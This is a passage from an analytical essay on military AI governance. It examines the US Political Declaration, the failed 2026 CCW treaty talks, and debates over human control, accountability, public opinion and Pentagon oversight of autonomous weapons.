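Horowitz has defended the Declaration on more practical grounds. At CSIS, while he was still an official, he described its norms as "good governance" that every country should be able to support, since nobody wants systems that make miscalculation more likely. He hoped that Russia and China would join. Two years later, out of office, he and Kahn argued in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that armed forces want to learn how to use AI safely but are deploying it under "a patchwork of haphazard policies", if they have any. They think UN efforts at binding regulation risk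 losing touch with what is happening on the battlefield. On this view, a small country with no policy on military AI gains more from a tested American model and some expert help than from years of talks in Geneva.

### Whether any state changed its conduct

The Declaration produced some of the practical cooperation Horowitz had in mind. In March 2024, delegates from 46 of the 53 endorsing countries met in College Park, Maryland, with observers from 14 other countries, GovConExec reported. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reports that the delegates chose those five countries to lead a year of working groups on new safeguards and planned to meet again in 2025. But the process stopped when the US administration changed that year, according to Just Security. Horowitz and Kahn also refer to the Declaration's help for other states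 as work "previously done".

No endorsing state appears to have said publicly that it changed a weapon, a policy or an operation because of the Declaration. This is only weak evidence that the Declaration had no effect, because armed forces are secretive and the working groups had only about a year. Still, a large effect seems unlikely. The State Department described the Declaration as building on existing Pentagon policy and practice, so the United States had little to change. NATO members already had similar principles, and Horowitz told CSIS that America's closest allies think very similarly about many of these issues. Depp argued that, in general, talking only to those who already agree "does little to change behavior". The states most likely to have changed were those with no policy of their own, and nobody seems to have published a study of them.

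American support for voluntary norms then weakened. At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the United States and China declined to endorse the non-binding outcome document. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending had signed it at first, though the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45. Horowitz and Kahn respond that middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain should lead instead, and that REAIM could take over the Declaration's work of helping other states.

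### The November 2026 review conference

By October 2026, seven of the treaty's supporters wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol (a binding addition to the CCW) in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 2028 instead (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). When the conference opened in Geneva in November, a clear majority backed the 2028 plan.

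The United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) summarises the American working paper of 4 November. In that paper, the United States argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it. It also argued that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians.

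The Declaration's history supports the argument about speed, since governments rewrote its text within nine months. But the United States dropped the process without having to withdraw from anything. The worry about separate regimes also applies to voluntary norms, because only 58 states accepted the Declaration.

According to Løvold, supporters of a treaty gave ground all week. On Thursday, "consider and formulate" appeared in the draft as an alternative to "negotiate". The proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, and finally an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone, and the instrument's legal force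 was still undecided.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia in his headline. By his account, both countries weakened the text during the week, but Russia held out at the end. It is unclear whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock version if Russia had.

Governments still disagree about definitions, but a majority was ready to negotiate a treaty anyway, and the consensus rule let a few opponents block the talks. The United States cannot fairly cite the failure of the talks as independent evidence that a treaty is unrealistic, because its own opposition helped cause that failure.

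The conference therefore shows only that binding rules are out of reach in the CCW while major powers oppose them. Governments negotiated the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, and Wareham argued in 2023 that like-minded states could conclude a treaty this way in 15 months or less. The United States and Russia would presumably not join, and Horowitz and Kahn's worry about losing touch with the battlefield would then be a serious one. But voluntary norms currently have the same gap, since Russia and China never endorsed the Declaration and the United States has stopped working on it.

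## The dispute over human responsibility and the pace of adoption

Neither the Political Declaration nor the Pentagon's directive requires a person to approve each strike. Horowitz explained in his May 2025 essay that the directive's omission was intentional. He suggests dropping talk of humans "in" or "on" the loop and asking instead for an informed human decision before the weapon goes into action.

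### The missile that finds its own target

Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile fired where jamming has cut all communications. A commander has already authorised the use of force. An operator launches the missile, which turns on its seeker, searches with a computer-vision algorithm and flies into the target it identifies. Nobody can override it after launch. Horowitz finds human judgment in both the commander's authorisation and the operator's launch. He considers this no different from firing an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile already in service, except that the new seeker is smarter.

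A defender of meaningful human control would say that Horowitz overlooks the important difference, which is who selects the target. A pilot with an AIM-120 normally picks out an aircraft on radar and decides to shoot at it. The operator of the new missile decides only that something in that part of the sky is worth shooting at, and the software picks the object. The operator makes a real decision but does not decide to destroy the particular aircraft that the missile hits, and nobody is in a position to notice if an airliner has strayed into the area.

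Horowitz's harder case is an uncrewed aircraft with orders to attack enemy bombers. It launches missiles whenever it identifies a bomber, so a single authorisation may cover several attacks, and the only human judgment is the commander's decision to approve the mission. Human Rights Watch rejected this kind of arrangement in 2016, when it asked for control over "individual attacks, not simply overall operations".

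Ten years before the essay, Horowitz was readier to use his critics' vocabulary. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, proposed three components of such control:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful;
- designers have tested the weapon, and operators have the training to control it effectively.

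A person who presses a firing button whenever a light bulb comes on would fail this test, despite being in the loop. A pilot who fires a missile that can't be called back would pass, because a trained pilot knows how the missile will behave. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed a stricter standard that demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" and a way to abort the attack. The two men rejected it, writing that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult.

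The imaginary missile could meet the 2015 definition of "meaningful human control" if the operator knew enough about what was flying nearby. Horowitz now objects that the phrase implies unrealistic supervision, but his objection applies to only one reading of it, and he helped write the more practical 2015 definition. But the 2015 paper left open whether control must apply to each attack or only to the larger operation. Whether the uncrewed bomber-hunter meets the definition depends entirely on the answer, and in 2025 Horowitz simply assumes that approving the mission is enough.

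The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) supplies much of the missing argument. He holds that people can control a weapon in advance by limiting where and when it operates and what it may attack. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites, or use it near farms only at night. Used this way, the weapon extends the commander's will even though nobody is watching it. Wood excludes weapons that go on learning after launch, and he assumes that the people who deploy them act in good faith. His defence is persuasive for a missile that flies for a few minutes over a known battlefield, but it gets weaker as the weapon searches for longer and over a wider area, because the commander can rule out less in advance.

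### Dignity, blame and changing circumstances

Most of the ethicists who object to autonomous weapons were not responding to Horowitz. He surveyed their arguments in an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, in which he was more hesitant than he is now.

Philosophers have also made the dignity objection that Stop Killer Robots raised at the UN. Peter Asaro wrote that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes." In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, Horowitz (2016) granted that this argument has "moral force" but suspected that it romanticises war. He cited the nearly 60,000 casualties the British army suffered on the first day of the Somme, and asked why being shot by a machine should be worse than being hit by a cruise missile or set on fire.

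The comparison shows that war was already undignified before automation, but that is a poor reason to make it more so. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, two scholars of the ethics of war, also deny that the objection depends on idealizing soldiers. They were replying in 2025 to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who thinks autonomous weapons might follow the law better than people do. They argue that the laws of war were written for flawed human beings who nevertheless understand what killing is, and that a machine lacks that understanding however accurate it becomes.

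Another objection is that responsibility exists only in name when nobody could foresee the strike. Horowitz associates it with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who published "Killer Robots" in 2007. If a robot soldier clearing a building kills the civilians inside, the programmer may never have imagined the situation, and the commander may have had no reason to expect the robot's behaviour. Horowitz suggests holding the commander accountable anyway, as armies generally do when troops commit crimes. He concedes that this may be unfair if the robot malfunctioned, but thinks it would make commanders careful about using robots.

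He also notes that nobody was held personally accountable when an American Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003, and he asks why autonomous weapons should face a higher standard. The example helps his opponents at least as much as it helps him, because no individual answered for the deaths even though the Patriot had a crew and a chain of command. Horowitz's assurance that a human is always accountable therefore establishes who approved the weapon, but not whether that person will face any consequences when it kills the wrong people.

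Schwarz and Renic also argue, against Heller, that programming a weapon beforehand is not the same as deciding to kill in the moment. Heller had noted that soldiers sometimes fire into an area without knowing who is there, but they reply that such a soldier still understands what it means to kill someone. The timing also matters in practice, because a soldier may see an enemy putting down his rifle and hold fire, an example Horowitz gives himself, while a commander who authorised the attack an hour earlier cannot. How much this matters depends on the weapon. Little changes during a missile's short flight, but Horowitz accepted in 2016 that a missile able to loiter for days and hunt particular individuals would raise questions that simpler ones do not.

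Horowitz sounded more confident in a March 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He said the ethical arguments against an autonomous weapon "are not that persuasive, frankly" if it hits its target more reliably than "the 18-year-old on their fifth cigarette" and a human is still accountable for its use.

This is a good answer to people who expect autonomous weapons to make more mistakes, but it does not address the dignity objection, which would apply even to a perfect weapon. It also assumes the accountability that Sparrow questions. Horowitz's concession that weapons aimed at individual people are harder to justify does not answer these objections either, because he bases it on the difficulty of proving such weapons reliable.

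The better performance is still largely hypothetical in the settings that worry critics most. Schwarz and Renic found that Heller's figure of nearly 95% accuracy in spotting weapons came from a company's promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Their doubts about computer vision may soon be outdated, but accuracy in a shopping mall will still be poor evidence of accuracy on a battlefield.

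In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) draws on a mistake he made in 2009 while commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an enemy target, and he gave the order to fire. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have caught the contradiction in his information, but he would not let it make the decision, because he believes computers lack the judgment to tell a child at play from a child planting a bomb. He admits that his story shows how badly human judgment can fail.

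Ramos and Horowitz agree on more than Ramos's title suggests. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, and Horowitz's rule of thumb is that they suit "cleaner" battlefields. Horowitz also expects an autonomous tank to need a good deal of human oversight. But he is describing current technology, while Ramos believes that more data and computing power will not solve the problem in close combat.

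### Horowitz's survey experiment

Human Rights Watch has also argued that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience. The phrase comes from the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed Americans and found that most opposed the weapons.

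Horowitz tested how firm that opposition was in an experiment he published in 2016. Some respondents answered a version of Carpenter's question without any context. Others first read scenarios in which the weapons would protect American troops, or in which they were or were not more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that it was "too early" to say that public opposition meant the weapons violated the Martens Clause.

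Unlike most of his critics, Carpenter answered Horowitz by name, in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). By her account, 48% of respondents who got no context opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure, while 50% were still opposed after the favourable framing. Oddly, opposition was no lower with that framing than without context. Perhaps support grew mainly among people who had been undecided.

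She mainly objected that Horowitz had asked people to imagine the weapons' benefits but none of their harms, such as civilian deaths or a loss of control. In her view, he had therefore measured how far people will set their morals aside when an expert invites them to.

In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) replied that Carpenter had already shown that people opposed autonomous weapons, so he tested what might weaken their opposition. He expected unfavourable scenarios to strengthen it. He also said that his paper neither supported nor opposed a ban and did not measure the public conscience. In a longer version of the reply, he added that a person's conscience may weigh costs and benefits.

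The experiment shows that opinion can change, but not that opposition would fade in a real debate, where people would also hear about the accidents. Horowitz acknowledged that his sample did not represent the American population. A later Ipsos poll of 26 countries, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and conducted in December 2018, found 61% opposed to autonomous weapons and 22% in favour, according to Human Rights Watch (2019).

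*Algorithmic Aversion?* reports a later experiment with 999 Americans that bears more directly on Horowitz's argument. Participants chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for an attack on insurgents. Support for the autonomous drone rose sharply when they read that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify its target. Telling them that a commander would take responsibility made no detectable difference, and there was limited evidence that worries about dignity drove opposition. So Horowitz's appeal to performance, but not his appeal to accountability, seems to persuade people.

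The result about errors seems to hold outside the United States. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of error, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* This finding is a problem for campaigners who cite the polls, because support for a ban could shrink if the weapons became more accurate. It doesn't show whether the dignity objection is correct.

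### Jamming and the incentive to test

Horowitz argues for "responsible speed" partly because, he says, officers misread the rules and hold back from useful weapons. This is plausible, and he was well placed to see it, but his essay gives no example of a weapon that the confusion delayed.

His argument from jamming has better evidence. He told Schneider that some Ukrainian crews turned to fibre-optic cables to get around Russian jamming. These cables can stretch for kilometres but can be cut. Other crews now use drones with "last-mile autonomy", which can continue to the target if the link fails in the final kilometre.

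This makes a strong case for letting a drone finish an attack that a person began, but a weaker one for letting the drone choose its target, because in the last-mile version a pilot has usually picked the target already. Horowitz needs the case for letting drones choose targets to hold in an Indo-Pacific war, where the distances are much greater.

Horowitz also relies on the armed forces' own interest in testing their weapons properly. But Schwarz and Renic, writing about the field in general, see the opposite pressure, a "fetishization of speed" in which fear of rival powers silences people who urge caution. Horowitz and Scharre made a similar point in 2015, warning that the desire for a battlefield advantage could push militaries towards weapons that reduce human control, particularly if they felt they had to keep pace with others.

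Armies have an incentive to build reliable weapons, but it mostly protects the army that uses them. A drone that always finds enemy tanks but sometimes destroys a tractor may still be a very good weapon for the army that owns it.

A Russian drone strike killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, in July 2026. Castellanos-Jankiewicz counts it among the killings by autonomous weapons that call for new law, but Sparrow is less sure that it belongs there. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he says that the Russians had designed the drone to recognise propane tanks and launched it towards a particular petrol station, so people had chosen both the kind of target and the place. The Israeli Harpy, which circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it, has long had a comparable ability. Sparrow considered it new that Russia had used such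 a drone, with a widely available Nvidia chip, and that civilians had died.

If Sparrow's description is right, the drone probably did what its makers wanted, so neither more testing nor the military's wish for a dependable weapon would have saved those three people. The case fits Horowitz's view that the law should focus on the people who launch a weapon. But it also shows that his argument about incentives offers civilians little when those people do not care about them.

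### Trusting the Pentagon and its commanders

Schneider raised a version of this worry about the United States, asking Horowitz what the legal safeguards were worth if the defence secretary told commanders to kill everyone on a boat. Horowitz answered that this was "a Pentagon-following-the-law issue" and not an AI issue. He said that anyone who believed the Pentagon was not following the law had a reason not to do business with it at all.

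Horowitz is right that an army can break the law with any weapon. But he opposes a ban because he trusts the Pentagon to test its weapons, review them and obey the law, so doubts about the Pentagon count directly against his position. Those doubts have grown more pressing since the June 2026 order to rewrite the directive. Autonomy also adds a problem of its own, because a missile cannot refuse an unlawful order the way a soldier can.

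Trust was also an issue in the Pentagon's public quarrel with the AI company Anthropic in 2026. By Horowitz's account, Anthropic thought that large language models, the technology behind its chatbot Claude, were not ready to power autonomous weapons. He agreed, and doubted that such a weapon would pass the Pentagon's review. As far as he knew, the Pentagon had not asked for one, so the company was worried about a possible future request. Schneider suspected that domestic surveillance had caused more of the dispute.

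Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in October, Horowitz and Kahn attribute part of the rupture between Anthropic and the Pentagon to definitions, because Anthropic referred to "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon to "autonomous weapon systems". They explain that a weapon cut off from its base needs narrow software that runs on board, and that using a language model would make testing much harder for no clear benefit.

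On this account, the dispute is poor evidence that haste was weakening the Pentagon's tests. But it suggests that a major supplier was unwilling to rely on the Pentagon's review alone, even though Horowitz expected that review to reach the same conclusion as the company.

Horowitz told Schneider that he was not very concerned about a rogue drone swarm, since American forces are cautious with weapons and a responsible person would have to activate it. He worries more that senior leaders who know little about AI will trust its advice too much. The Maven Smart System, for example, gathers intelligence into a dashboard for commanders and may come to recommend increasingly specific courses of action. Soldiers in the field have training and standard procedures to guard against automation bias, but these do not necessarily apply to senior leaders.

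There is already some evidence that people may defer too readily to machines. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that people using Maven could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, clicking "Accept, Accept, Accept". This supports Horowitz's view that a human in the loop guarantees very little, since the work sounds much like pressing a button whenever a bulb lights up. But it is also a problem for his alternative, which would let weapons search and strike alone because a commander has exercised judgment beforehand. He most fears that commanders will leave their judgment to a machine at that earlier stage.
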